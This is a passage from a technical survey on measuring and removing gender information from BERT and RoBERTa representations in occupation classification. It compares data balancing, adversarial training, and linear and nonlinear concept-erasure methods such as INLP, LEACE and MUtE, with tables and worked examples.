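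*Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (Steed, Panda and colleagues, 2022) reached the opposite conclusion. According to Tokpo and colleagues, it found that bias in the pretrained model contributed little to the bias of classifiers based on RoBERTa. Tokpo and colleagues object that it paired Sent-Debias with LPBS, because LPBS measures associations inside the model that Sent-Debias does not change.

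Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, ran similar experiments with BERT-base on the same two tasks, classifying occupations and detecting toxic comments, and largely agree. They added random noise to BERT's word vectors in one experiment and replaced all its pretrained weights with random ones in another, then fine-tuned it on scrubbed biographies. The gaps between women and men stayed much the same. Since the model with random weights kept nothing from pretraining, the task data alone were enough to produce the gaps.

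They also estimated how the two sources contribute across occupations, using the regression

log(TPR for "she" / TPR for "he") = β₀ + β₁ · upstream bias + β₂ · share of women in the task data

Upstream bias here is how much more strongly BERT associates the occupation with "she" than with "he" before fine-tuning. The coefficient for the task data was larger than the one for upstream bias, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the two variables are on different scales. The task-data variable is a share between 0 and 1, while upstream bias is a difference in log probabilities. They are also likely to be correlated, since the same social patterns shape both the pretraining text and the biographies.

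These findings are compatible if the two tasks differ in how strongly their labels correlate with gender. In Bias in Bios, occupation correlates strongly with gender, so training pushes a classifier to use gender regardless of the encoder's original stereotypes. Film ratings probably correlate much less with the gender of the people in a review. The task data would then add little bias, and most of the classifier's bias would come from small preferences the encoder learned in pretraining.

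### Changing the task data under a frozen encoder

All of these studies fine-tuned the encoder in their main experiments. With a frozen one, the task data can act only on the head. Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, provide the most direct test of how much that matters. They trained a linear head on the first-token vectors of frozen RoBERTa-base, using four versions of the Bias in Bios training data. Dividing their summed TPR gaps by the 28 occupations gives these averages:

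| Training data for the head | Occupation accuracy | Average TPR gap, in points | Correlation with the share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.4% | 11.0 | 0.84 |
| Subsampled | 83.1% | 5.8 | 0.16 |
| Oversampled | 81.5% | 5.5 | 0.44 |
| Scrubbed | 80.7% | 11.3 | 0.81 |

Subsampling drops biographies until each occupation has as many women as men, and oversampling repeats biographies to reach the same balance. Each method roughly halved the gap without changing the encoder. The covariance formula for a linear head predicts this, because gender no longer helps predict occupation once every occupation has the same share of women. Some of the remaining gap is probably sampling noise.

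Scrubbing didn't help here, although it did in the recruitment study. Orgad and colleagues describe scrubbing only the training text, so the test biographies probably still contained pronouns. A classifier head that learned to use "husband" or "mother" would then also respond to "he" and "she", as De-Arteaga and colleagues found with older word vectors.

Baksi and colleagues report the opposite pattern for fine-tuned BERT. Balancing women and men within each occupation left the gaps unchanged, but the gaps shrank in every occupation when they deleted the 75 words in the biographies whose BERT vectors were closest to those of "he" or "she". Pronouns had already been removed from the biographies, so balancing had a weaker gender signal to counteract. That may explain part of the conflict, though probably not why balancing had no effect at all.

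### Debiasing that disappears with a new head

Balanced task data can make a classifier fairer without removing gender from its vectors. Orgad and colleagues tested for this by fine-tuning RoBERTa on each version of the data, freezing the encoder, and training a new head on the original biographies. This resembles downloading a debiased encoder and using it frozen with ordinary data.

A linear MDL probe measured the remaining gender information as compression. A compression of 4 means the gender labels take a quarter as many bits to send when the receiver has the vectors, and a compression of 1 means the vectors don't help.

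| Data for fine-tuning | Compression | Average TPR gap, original head | Average TPR gap, new head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.1 | 8.5 points | 8.9 points |
| Subsampled | 3.6 | 5.7 points | 7.7 points |
| Oversampled | 8.5 | 7.7 points | 9.3 points |
| Scrubbed | 1.7 | 7.2 points | 7.1 points |

Subsampling looked best at first, but about 60% of its advantage over the original data disappeared with the new head. Oversampling was worse because it made gender easier to extract, and the new head had a larger gap than without debiasing. Only scrubbing kept its full benefit. The encoder fine-tuned on scrubbed text contained much less gender information, and the new head's gap was 20% smaller than with the original data.

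The scrubbing result is the best evidence here that debiasing an encoder can reduce bias in a new classifier trained on the frozen encoder. But the evidence is narrow, because both classifiers predicted occupations from the same dataset. Orgad and colleagues warn that reusing a superficially debiased encoder for another task, as in the transfer approach of Jin and colleagues, could unexpectedly bring the bias back.

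In the models with new heads, compression was also more closely related to summed TPR gaps than CEAT, a version of WEAT for contextual vectors. Compression accounted for 45% of the variation in those gaps, and CEAT accounted for 4%. Before the retraining, neither accounted for more than 5%. The pattern was similar but weaker with DeBERTa, a newer encoder, where compression accounted for 20% after retraining and CEAT for 10%.

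The compression figures may also help explain why debiasing the weights is hard. Off-the-shelf RoBERTa had a compression of 10.1, but RoBERTa with random weights still reached 5.6. Even an untrained network preserves enough of the difference between "he" and "she" for a linear probe to detect it. Removing stereotypes that the encoder learned in pretraining would not remove that difference.

### When the adversary fails but gender remains

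Adversarial training targets the gender information itself more directly, but Elazar and Goldberg showed that this information can remain even when the adversary does no better than guessing. They trained a recurrent network to predict whether a tweet mentioned another user, while training an adversary to predict the author's gender from the network's vectors. The data contained equal numbers of women and men, so chance was 50%.

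By the end of training, the adversary's accuracy was within about half a point of chance. But a new classifier with the same architecture, trained on the same data after the encoder was frozen, predicted gender from the encoder's vectors with 58.5% accuracy. Without adversarial training, the figure was 60.1%, so the method removed only about a sixth of the detectable leakage.

A likely reason is that the adversary has to learn from vectors that keep changing. Training adjusts the encoder's weights to counter whatever cue the adversary is currently using, which may only disguise the cue. A classifier trained after the encoder is frozen has time to find the cue.

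Stronger adversaries reduced leakage somewhat. With five adversaries at once, the fresh classifier's accuracy on gender fell to 54.1%, and accuracy on the main task fell from 77.5% to 74.3%. Larger adversaries and a greater weight on the adversarial loss also helped in some settings, but no version eliminated the leakage, and too much weight prevented the network from learning its main task.

### Does the leakage carry over to new data?

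A year later, Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, questioned what the fresh classifier had found. (Elazar was one of the co-authors.) The original tweets came from only 436 people, and the training and test tweets were random parts of the same collection. A classifier could therefore succeed by using patterns that happened to hold in that sample. Barrett and colleagues repeated the experiment and applied the gender classifiers, without retraining, to other texts:

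| Test data | Without adversarial training | With adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets held out from the original collection | 56.8% | 53.7% |
| Tweets by 100 other people | 50.9% | 52.6% |
| Another set of labelled tweets | 51.6% | 50.7% |
| Hotel reviews | 50.4% | 49.3% |
| Other social media | 50.3% | 48.3% |

The classifiers' accuracy was close to chance outside the original collection. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the classifiers relied on correlations specific to one sample, which would not bias the model's decisions on new data. They also showed 28 people some of the tweets that the classifiers had labelled most confidently, and these raters could not reliably tell whether a man or a woman had written them.

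Barrett and colleagues say the results of their re-examination don't show whether adversarial training works. The classifiers failed on new data even when the encoder had not been debiased, so there was little general gender information for an adversary to remove. Age was an exception, since a classifier could still predict it from blogs with 55.1% accuracy after adversarial training.

Their objection applies less to Bias in Bios. A tweet may contain no sign of its author's gender, whereas an unscrubbed biography states the person's gender outright. The 99.4% accuracy for BERT's [CLS] vector was also measured on about 99,000 biographies that the probe had not seen. The objection matters more for scrubbed text, where the remaining cues are subtler and may differ between collections. The probe that Schröder and colleagues trained on other datasets did poorly on biographies, which also suggests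 that a probe's results may not carry over from one collection to another.

Both papers suggest that anyone who plans to use a debiased encoder should check it with a new probe, which the encoder has not adapted to, and test that probe on data from people and sources not used in the debiasing.

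## How much gender information can a linear edit of the vector remove?

Another option, known as concept erasure, leaves BERT unchanged and edits the vectors it produces. The linear version multiplies every [CLS] vector by the same fixed matrix before the head is trained. This can eliminate all the gender information that a linear classifier would normally learn to use, while removing only one of the vector's 768 dimensions. A small neural network can still recover gender from what remains.

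### Linear guardedness and equal means

The goal of a linear edit is linear guardedness, meaning that no linear classifier can predict gender from the vectors better than a constant guess. *Null It Out* measures prediction by accuracy, while *LEACE* uses expected loss, the quantity to be minimised in training. *LEACE* requires the condition to hold for every convex loss, including the log loss used in logistic regression. Under the *LEACE* definition, vectors are linearly guarded exactly when women and men have the same average vector.

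To see why, suppose that both groups have the average vector μ. A linear classifier gives each person a score s(x) = w·x + b. When a loss L is convex, a group's average loss is at least as large as the loss at its average score, a fact called Jensen's inequality:

E[ L(s(x), z) | Z = z ] ≥ L(w·μ + b, z)

The right-hand side is the loss from giving everyone in both groups the same score, w·μ + b. A constant guess therefore does at least as well as the classifier, whatever its weights are.

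If the mean vectors for each gender differ, the vectors have a nonzero covariance with gender. A linear classifier can use that covariance to improve on a constant guess, as in the first training step of an occupation classifier. Equal means, zero covariance and linear guardedness (no linear classifier can improve on a constant guess) are therefore equivalent.

However, equal means don't rule out high accuracy. Suppose a linear score is 0 for every man, +1 for 90% of women and −9 for the other 10%. Both groups average 0, but if they are equally large, a cut-off at 0.5 classifies 95% of people correctly. Logistic regression on this score would not find that cut-off, because its best weight is zero, but a direct search for the most accurate cut-off would. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about AUROC, a measure of how well a score ranks pairs of people.

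### Iterative nullspace projection

*Null It Out* introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which repeatedly trains a gender classifier and deletes the direction it uses:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict gender from the current vectors. Its weights form a vector w.
2. Subtract from every vector its component along w, so that x becomes x − w(w·x)/(w·w).
3. Train a new classifier on the edited vectors and repeat, until a new classifier does no better than guessing.

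After step 2, w·x is zero for every vector x, so the old classifier gives them all the same score. The vectors for which w·x is zero form the nullspace of w. A new classifier may still be able to predict gender from another direction, so the procedure repeats. Each new direction is perpendicular to the earlier ones, and n rounds remove at most n dimensions. The finished edit is a single matrix that combines all the projections.

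*Null It Out* also describes a variant that targets conditional leakage. In each round, the classifier trains only on biographies from one randomly chosen occupation, so it learns, for example, how the vectors of female nurses differ from those of male nurses. The BERT experiment used this variant with 300 classifiers, or about 11 per occupation.

### Projecting out the difference in means

If equal means are enough, there is no need to train a classifier at all. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, propose mean projection, which deletes the direction in which the two averages differ. With δ = μ(women) − μ(men), the edit is

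x′ = x − δ(δ·x)/(δ·δ)

Applied to δ itself, this gives zero, so the averages coincide afterwards.

Haghighatkhah and colleagues judge an edit by how many errors it forces the best linear classifier to make. Outliers are a concern under this measure because a few extreme vectors, like those of the women who scored −9 above, can pull a group's mean away from most of its members. The researchers therefore also propose a version based on the Tukey median, a multidimensional median that outliers affect much less. They prove that this version forces a minimum number of errors, but with 768 numbers per vector and 100,000 people in the smaller group, that minimum is only 131. No projection along a single direction can guarantee more. The Tukey median is also very slow to compute in so many dimensions, so they recommend using means in practice.

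### LEACE

Mean projection usually changes the vectors more than it needs to. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) achieves linear guardedness with the smallest expected squared change, E‖x′ − x‖². For two groups, it also subtracts a multiple of δ from each vector, but it calculates the multiple differently:

x′ = x − δ · m(x), where m(x) = δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)

Here μ is the average of all the vectors and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each number in a vector varies and how the numbers vary together.

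An edit of this form equalises the means if m(x) is on average 1 higher for women than for men. If m(x) averages zero overall, the expected squared change is ‖δ‖² times the variance of m(x). The best choice is therefore the m(x) with the lowest variance among those whose averages differ by 1 between the groups. The factor Σ⁻¹ achieves this by giving less weight to directions in which the vectors vary more. *LEACE* proves that no other linear edit with an added constant does better, and that the same edit is also best for many other distance measures.

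Geometrically, LEACE rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in all directions, deletes the directions that covary with the attribute, and then undoes the rescaling. This description also covers attributes with more than two values.

Someone fitting the edit needs gender labels, but can then apply it to a new biography without knowing the person's gender.

### A worked example in two dimensions

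In an example with equally many women and men, the average vector is (1, 0.5) for women and (−1, −0.5) for men, so the difference δ is (2, 1). Within each group, the first number has a variance of 1, the second has a variance of 4, and the two are uncorrelated. The first number predicts gender better because the group averages are further apart on it and it varies less within each group.

The overall covariance combines the variation within the groups with the difference between them:

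Σ = diag(1, 4) + ¼ · δδᵀ, which has variances of 2 and 4.25 and a covariance of 0.5

Σ⁻¹δ is then proportional to (8, 1). The two edits are

- LEACE: x′ = x − (2, 1)(8x₁ + x₂)/17
- mean projection: x′ = x − (2, 1)(2x₁ + x₂)/5

LEACE subtracts (2, 1) × 8.5/17 from the average woman's vector, and mean projection subtracts (2, 1) × 2.5/5. Both equal (1, 0.5), so either method moves the average woman to (0, 0), and the average man ends up there too.

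The edits can move the same person's vector by different amounts. Someone at (0, 4) is unusual only on the second number, which carries little information about gender. Mean projection moves this person to (−1.6, 3.2), while LEACE moves them only to about (−0.47, 3.76).

The expected squared change is ‖δ‖² = 5 times the variance of the subtracted multiple. That variance is 140.25/289 for LEACE and 14.25/25 for mean projection, so the changes are about 2.43 and 2.85. An editor who knew everyone's gender could subtract the group averages directly, and the change would be only 1.25.

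### Why INLP needs many directions

The same example shows why one round of INLP is usually not enough. If both groups follow bell curves, the best linear classifier also uses the weighted sum 8x₁ + x₂, and it is about 85% accurate. INLP then deletes the direction (8, 1), although the means differ along (2, 1):

| Edit | Difference in means afterwards | Expected squared change |
|---|---|---|
| One round of INLP | (−0.09, 0.74) | 2.16 |
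| Two rounds of INLP | (0, 0) | 6.25 |
| Mean projection | (0, 0) | 2.85 |
| LEACE | (0, 0) | 2.43 |

After one round of INLP, a new classifier can still reach about 57%. A second round removes the rest of the difference, but only by deleting the one remaining dimension, so every vector becomes zero. LEACE uses the classifier's weighted sum to decide how much to subtract, but subtracts along the direction in which the means differ. One round of INLP would be enough only if the classifier's weights pointed in that same direction.

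The type of classifier adds to the problem. For GloVe and BERT, *Null It Out* used support vector machines, which look for the widest gap between two groups. Haghighatkhah and colleagues point out that the direction this method finds depends mainly on the vectors near the gap, and hardly at all on those deep inside each group. Removing that direction can close the gap while leaving the vectors for most women and most men separated.

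Their experiment with GloVe word vectors used the 7,500 most male-biased and 7,500 most female-biased words, so chance accuracy was 50%. A single mean projection lowered a linear classifier's accuracy from 100% to 50.6%, while INLP needed 14 rounds to reach 50.5%. This suggests that, at least for linear classifiers, the dozens to hundreds of gender directions that *Null It Out* found in GloVe mostly reflect the INLP procedure.

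Learning the directions from data removes more gender information than choosing them by hand. In *Null It Out*, ten rounds of INLP lowered accuracy on the GloVe words to 54.4%, while removing ten directions defined by pairs such as "he" and "she" lowered it only to 80.7%.

INLP's extra rounds also change the vectors in ways that have little to do with gender. Haghighatkhah and colleagues compared the three nearest neighbours of 40 random words before and after each edit. INLP changed 43 of the 120 neighbours, and mean projection changed 8. INLP also raised the correlation with human ratings on a standard test of word similarity from 0.373 to 0.489, but this improvement seems to come mostly from having fewer dimensions rather than from removing gender. One mean projection followed by 34 projections along random directions gave almost the same result, averaging 0.478 over 500 runs.

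Such side effects matter to researchers who delete a property from a model to test whether the model uses it. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) use these two methods for that reason in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. *LEACE* reports that, in a test of this kind on BERT, INLP deleted 360 dimensions without fully removing part-of-speech information, whereas LEACE needed to delete only 17.

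### Results for frozen BERT

*LEACE* tested the methods on the [CLS] vectors of frozen BERT, using the Bias in Bios biographies. After LEACE deleted one direction, logistic regression could predict gender no better than chance. INLP did not reach chance even after deleting 100 directions. RLACE, an earlier method that searches for the directions by adversarial training, came close to chance but took about a hundred times as long as LEACE.

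*Null It Out* doesn't report gender accuracy for BERT, but both papers measured the effect on a linear occupation classifier:

| Vectors and head | Occupation accuracy | RMS of the TPR gaps | Correlation with the share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Null It Out*, original vectors | 80.9% | 0.184 | 0.883 |
| *Null It Out*, after INLP | 75.2% | 0.095 | 0.470 |
| *LEACE*, original vectors | 79.3% | 0.198 | 0.867 |
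| *LEACE*, after LEACE | 77.3% | 0.084 | 0.392 |
| *LEACE*, after LEACE, head refitted | 78.1% | 0.158 | not reported |

LEACE lowered occupation accuracy by two points and INLP by almost six. LEACE's gap of 0.084 is also smaller than INLP's 0.095, but it appears to come from a head fitted to the original vectors and then applied to the edited ones. When the experimenters refitted the head, LEACE's gap rose to 0.158. This is the better figure to compare with INLP's, because the procedure in *Null It Out* includes retraining the head. On that comparison, INLP reduced the gap by about half and LEACE by a fifth.

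INLP probably reduced the TPR gap more than LEACE because of the within-occupation variant, not the number of directions it removed. This variant targets differences between women and men in the same occupation, which are the groups the TPR gap compares. LEACE equalised the means only across the whole dataset.

Haghighatkhah and colleagues provide some support for this explanation. They calculated a mean difference for each of the 28 occupations and projected them all out, which left the head with an accuracy of 75.2% and a gap of 0.083 or 0.087 (the paper gives both figures). Their own run of INLP, with 300 classifiers, gave an accuracy of 74.7% and a gap of 0.065. Removing 28 directions therefore achieved most of the reduction in the gap. The similar accuracies also suggest that much of the loss in accuracy comes from removing gender within occupations, and less from INLP's extra rounds.

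He and colleagues have since developed TC-LEACE, a version of LEACE that uses a direct formula to equalise the means within each task label. They tested it on image encoders with two-label tasks, so its performance on BERT and 28 occupations is unknown. Guarding gender within each occupation also differs from guarding it overall. They prove that when a two-label task is correlated with the attribute, no edit can do both while keeping a linear signal for the task.

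### Keeping the information about occupation

Because gender and occupation are correlated, deleting a gender direction can also weaken the signal for occupation. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, address this with SPLINCE. Their method removes the vector's covariance with gender and leaves its covariance with the task label exactly as it was. If P is the matrix that edits the centred vectors and c = Cov(x, Y) for a two-valued task label Y, the conditions are

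Pδ = 0 and Pc = c

Suppose that c points along (0, 1) in the two-dimensional example, so only the second number covaries with the task. Mean projection would turn (0, 1) into (−0.4, 0.8), and LEACE would turn it into about (−0.12, 0.94). The edit that meets both conditions is

x′ = x − (2, 1)x₁/2

This edit leaves (0, 1) unchanged, and its expected squared change is 2.50, slightly more than LEACE's 2.43. If c pointed in the same direction as δ, the conditions would contradict each other, so no such edit would exist.

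The advantage of SPLINCE can disappear when someone retrains the head. Holstege and colleagues prove that edits that delete the same directions lead to identical predictions if the head is then refitted without regularisation, meaning without a penalty on large weights. In the example, all three edits keep only the quantity 2x₂ − x₁:

| Edit | Edited vector |
|---|---|
| Mean projection | (−1, 2)(2x₂ − x₁)/5 |
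| LEACE | (−1, 8)(2x₂ − x₁)/17 |
| SPLINCE | (0, 1)(2x₂ − x₁)/2 |

A new head can compensate for the different directions and scales by adjusting its weights, so the choice between these methods matters mainly when the old head stays in use or when regularisation penalises large weights. Regularisation is common, so the choice can matter in practice. But the difference for a frozen encoder is hard to estimate from the Bias in Bios experiment, because Holstege and colleagues fine-tuned BERT first and their task was only to distinguish professors from everyone else.

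### What a linear edit leaves behind

The edit guarantees equal means only on the data used to fit it. On new biographies, the averages may differ slightly because of sampling error, or by more if the texts come from a different source. *Null It Out* also assumes that the training data are plentiful and come from the same distribution as the test data. An organisation that fits the edit on web biographies and applies it to CVs therefore has no guarantee of equal means. He and colleagues add that a linear probe's failure on the fitting data provides no evidence about leakage on new data, because LEACE ensures that failure.

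Even when women and men have equal means, the two groups can differ in other ways. If half the women have a value of +1, the other half have −1 and every man has 0, both means are zero. A neural network could still separate women from men perfectly by computing the absolute value.

Nonlinear classifiers can still recover gender from real vectors after a linear edit. *Null It Out* reported that 35 rounds of INLP on the GloVe words reduced a linear classifier's accuracy from 100% to 49.3%, but a neural network with one hidden layer still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. Haghighatkhah and colleagues measured 81.6% with the same type of network after a single mean projection, so INLP's additional rounds gave no extra protection against it. The result also depends on the choice of nonlinear classifier, since a support vector machine with a radial basis function kernel, which can draw curved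 boundaries, did no better than chance after INLP.

After a linear edit, nonlinear classifiers can recover even more gender information from BERT's [CLS] vector, where Saillenfest and Lemberger's probe still predicted gender with 98.6% accuracy. Nonlinear erasers can remove more of this information, but *LEACE* conjectures that no practical edit can prevent every nonlinear classifier from recovering gender without destroying other information, unless the edit's designer knows in detail how the data arose.

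## What does it cost to remove the nonlinear remainder?

After a linear edit, a small neural network can still recover gender almost perfectly from BERT's [CLS] vectors. Stronger edits can lower its accuracy to about 56%, close to the 53.5% expected from guessing, but they also lower an occupation classifier's accuracy from 80% to between 51% and 74%, depending on the method. The 74% result dates from October 2026, so earlier methods, rather than BERT, caused much of the loss reported before then.

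### Full independence

Nonlinear erasure aims for statistical independence between the edited vector x′ and gender:

p(x′ | woman) = p(x′ | man)

Removing the nonlinear remainder requires the two groups to have the same distribution of x′, whereas linear guardedness requires only the same average. When the distributions match, x′ contains no information about gender, so no classifier, linear or nonlinear, can use it to beat a constant guess.

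Replacing every biography's vector with zeros would also achieve this, so each method must also aim to preserve other information. Most of the methods below do so without occupation labels, so that the same edit can be used for several tasks.

### Two measures of dependence

Several methods use a kernel, a function that scores how similar two vectors are, to measure how far the representations are from being independent of gender. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel, k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖²/2σ²). It equals 1 for identical vectors and approaches 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the width σ.

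Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares similarity within each gender with similarity between them. If w and w̃ are the edited vectors of two randomly chosen women, and m and m̃ those of two randomly chosen men, then

MMD² = E[k(w, w̃)] + E[k(m, m̃)] − 2·E[k(w, m)]

With a Gaussian kernel, MMD² is zero only if the two distributions are identical. In the earlier example, half the women have the value +1, half have −1 and every man has 0. With σ = 1, the average similarity is 0.568 between two women, 1 between two men and 0.607 between a woman and a man. MMD² is therefore 0.568 + 1 − 1.213 = 0.355, which shows that the groups differ even though their means are equal.

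The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) asks whether people with similar vectors also tend to have the same gender. For n people, a common estimate is

HSIC = (1/n²) · trace(KHLH)

K is an n × n table of the similarities between their vectors, and L is the corresponding table for their gender labels. The matrix H subtracts the averages. If L contains 1 for two people of the same gender and 0 otherwise, HSIC equals 2p²(1 − p)² times MMD², where p is the share of women. In the example, which has equal numbers of women and men, HSIC is 0.355/8 = 0.044. The two measures therefore give the same test for a two-valued attribute, but HSIC also works for pairs of vectors.

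### Moving vectors to a probe's boundary

Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov (2023), in *Shielded Representations*, extended iterative nullspace projection to neural networks. Their method, iterative gradient-based projection (IGBP), trains a nonlinear gender probe and then moves each vector to a point where that probe is undecided. If f(x) is the probe's log-odds that the person is a woman, the step is

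x′ = x − f(x)·∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖²

The gradient ∇f(x) is the direction in which the log-odds rise fastest. This direction varies between vectors when the probe is a neural network, but it is the same for every vector when the probe is linear, and the formula then reduces to the projection in INLP.

Suppose half the women have the value +1 and half −1, while half the men have +0.1 and half −0.1. A probe with f(x) = |x| − 0.5 separates the women from the men perfectly. The IGBP step moves every positive value to +0.5 and every negative value to −0.5, so the two groups become identical. In a real network, the boundary is more complicated and a new probe may find other differences, so IGBP repeats the process.

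The usual loss for training probes would work badly here. Its gradient is close to zero for vectors the probe already classifies with confidence, so the most clearly gendered vectors would hardly move. Iskander and colleagues instead use a loss equal to half the squared log-odds, which is largest for those vectors.

On frozen BERT, Iskander and colleagues' method, IGBP, lowered gender accuracy from 99.3% to 69.7% and occupation accuracy only from 79.9% to 78.8%. In the same comparison, INLP left gender accuracy at 95.8% and lowered occupation accuracy by four points. IGBP removes a large part of the nonlinear signal with little loss of occupation accuracy, but 69.7% is still well above chance. IGBP also never tests directly whether the representations are independent of gender; it only makes successive probes fail.

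### Spreading vectors out or deleting dimensions

FaRM (2022) and KRaM (2023), both from Somnath Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, use ideas from rate-distortion theory. The rate of a set of vectors is roughly the number of bits needed to record them at a given precision, and it grows as the vectors spread out. As Saillenfest and Lemberger describe them, both methods use a neural network to spread out the vectors of each gender, so that women's vectors no longer form a cluster separate from men's. KRaM adds a kernel to the rate measure.

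Saillenfest and Lemberger object that a flexible network can distort unrelated information while removing gender information. They also argue that erasure must be irreversible, but these networks start out reversible and become nearly irreversible only through training.

Their own method, LEOPARD, allows just one kind of edit, an orthogonal projection that keeps r dimensions and deletes the other 768 − r. The projection matrix is P = UUᵀ, where the r columns of U are perpendicular and have length 1. Training adjusts U to minimise

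MMD²(women's Px, men's Px) + γ·‖UᵀU − I‖²

The second term keeps the columns close to perpendicular. In the version that worked best, an orthogonal form of LEACE first removes the linear signal, because the MMD term alone did not remove it well. Saillenfest and Lemberger also average over five kernel widths so that the measure can detect both coarse and fine differences between the groups.

LEOPARD's edit is linear, but its training objective covers differences that only a nonlinear classifier could use. The drawback is that the edit can't separate gender from other information within the same dimension. In the example with women at +1 and −1 and men at 0, it can only keep the number or delete it.

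### Reducing dependence in rounds

Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, train a neural network to minimise HSIC between its output and gender. To preserve other information, they reward dependence on the original vector x and on the current round's input xᵢ:

HSIC(x′, gender) − τ₁·HSIC(x′, x) − τ₂·HSIC(x′, xᵢ)

A version for a known task also rewards dependence on the occupation label. Obliviator normalises the vectors because a network could otherwise lower HSIC by shrinking its output until the kernel scores all vectors as nearly identical, even though a classifier could still tell them apart.

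These goals conflict, and a single round of training gave poor results. Accuracy for both gender and occupation fell at first, then levelled off and oscillated before gender accuracy reached chance. Obliviator instead alternates between two steps. It trains the network briefly, then finds features of the output that depend strongly on the original vector but have no covariance with gender. Those features become the input to the next round, which makes the information worth keeping more prominent.

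### Rebuilding the original vector

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, keep the HSIC penalty on gender but change how the method preserves everything else. They use an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses the input and a decoder reconstructs it. Theirs is conditional, meaning that the decoder also receives the person's gender:

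1. The encoder turns the 768-number [CLS] vector x into a vector x′ with 512 numbers.
2. The decoder tries to rebuild x from x′ and the gender label Z.
3. Training adjusts both networks to reduce ‖x − decoder(x′, Z)‖² + λ·HSIC(x′, Z).

The decoder already has the gender label, so x′ doesn't need to contain gender for the reconstruction to succeed, but it does need to contain everything else. After training, only the encoder is needed, so nobody has to supply a new person's gender.

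The argument for this design uses entropy, written H, which measures uncertainty. If x′ is independent of gender, the information it contains about the original vector is

I(x; x′) = H(x | Z) − H(x | x′, Z)

The first term is fixed by the data. The second is the uncertainty about x that remains once x′ and gender are known, and it is zero when x can be reconstructed perfectly from them. Among edited vectors independent of gender, one that allows perfect reconstruction therefore retains the most information about the original. Simai and colleagues show that Obliviator's objective lacks this property, because HSIC gives more weight to whatever the chosen kernel emphasizes.

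### Matching ranks within each gender

*MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026) starts from a similar account of the best possible erasure, building on *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (Chowdhury, Dubey and colleagues, 2025). Perfect erasure in this sense means that x′ contains no information about gender, and that anyone who knows both x′ and the person's gender can recover x exactly. The 2025 paper showed how to achieve this for a finite set of vectors by rearranging each group's vectors separately. It assumed that the two groups' sets of vectors are the same size and don't overlap, so each vector reveals the person's gender.

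MUtE extends the idea to continuous vectors. It applies the same rotation to all vectors, then replaces each number with a score based on its rank among people of the same gender. For example, a woman at the 84th percentile among women and a man at the 84th percentile among men both get a score of about +1. Repeating this 70 times with different rotations makes the two distributions increasingly similar.

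To edit a new person's vector, MUtE has to predict their gender from the original vector and then use that group's ranks. This is practical because gender probes on BERT are almost perfectly accurate. When the prediction is wrong, MUtE applies the other group's transformation, which leaves some errors in the edited data.

### What each method costs

The table compares the methods on frozen [CLS] vectors from Bias in Bios:

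| Edit | Gender accuracy | Occupation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| IGBP | 69.7% | 78.8% |
| FaRM | 58.8% | 55.6% |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% |
| LEOPARD, 150 dimensions | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| LEOPARD, 50 dimensions | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Obliviator, without occupation labels | about 56% | about 56% |
| Obliviator, with occupation labels | about 56% | about 61% |
| Conditional autoencoder | about 56% | about 74% |
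| MUtE | 53.2% | 70.2% |

Chance accuracy is about 53.5% for gender. Saillenfest and Lemberger put it at 33.5% for occupation, although always guessing "professor" would be right for only about 30% of the biographies. By either figure, an occupation classifier with 51.4% accuracy has lost more than half of its advantage over guessing.

The figures for the unedited vectors, FaRM, KRaM and LEOPARD come from Saillenfest and Lemberger, who wrote their own implementations of FaRM and KRaM. Simai and colleagues ran both Obliviator and the autoencoder, so those two can be compared fairly directly. At the same gender accuracy, the autoencoder preserved 18 more points of occupation accuracy than Obliviator without occupation labels, and 13 more than Obliviator with them.

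Small differences between studies mean little because the probes differ. Saillenfest and Lemberger averaged five runs of a standard small network. Simai and colleagues trained a network with five hidden layers three times on each set of vectors and kept the highest gender accuracy, which makes their test harder to pass. But they also ran each method with five random seeds and reported the seed with the best trade-off, which makes all the methods they ran look somewhat better than they would on average.

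Removing the last few points of gender accuracy lowers occupation accuracy the most. In LEOPARD, going from 150 to 50 dimensions lowered gender accuracy by 1.8 points and occupation accuracy by 11.4. The autoencoder loses less occupation accuracy but follows the same pattern. Between 200 and 500 passes through the training data, gender accuracy fell from 60.4% to 54.7% and occupation accuracy from 76.3% to 72.3%.

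Computing time is a minor drawback by comparison. On BERT, Simai and colleagues took about nine minutes to train the autoencoder on a data-centre GPU and estimated that a full run of Obliviator would take 25 minutes. MUtE edited the whole test set in 19 seconds.

### Is gender really gone?

Near-chance probe accuracy is not conclusive evidence that gender information has been removed. Akbari and colleagues describe a case in which neural-network probes did no better than guessing on vectors from a single-round encoder, while a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel predicted gender with about 80% accuracy. The neural networks also reached about 80% after the number of dimensions was reduced, so the original vectors had contained the information but the networks had failed to learn it.

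A similar caution applies to MUtE's results. Although the gender probe's accuracy of only 53.2% suggests complete erasure, the edited vectors still contained gender information. Saillenfest also trained an occupation head on these vectors, and its demographic parity sum was 0.391, down from 0.572. If the vectors were independent of gender, any predictions computed from them would be too, and the sum would be close to zero. With a sum of 0.391, someone who saw only each person's predicted occupation could guess gender with at least 57% accuracy on this test set, which is better than the probe did with the full vectors. Perhaps the occupation labels helped the head learn patterns that differ between women and men, which the probe would have had to learn without those labels.

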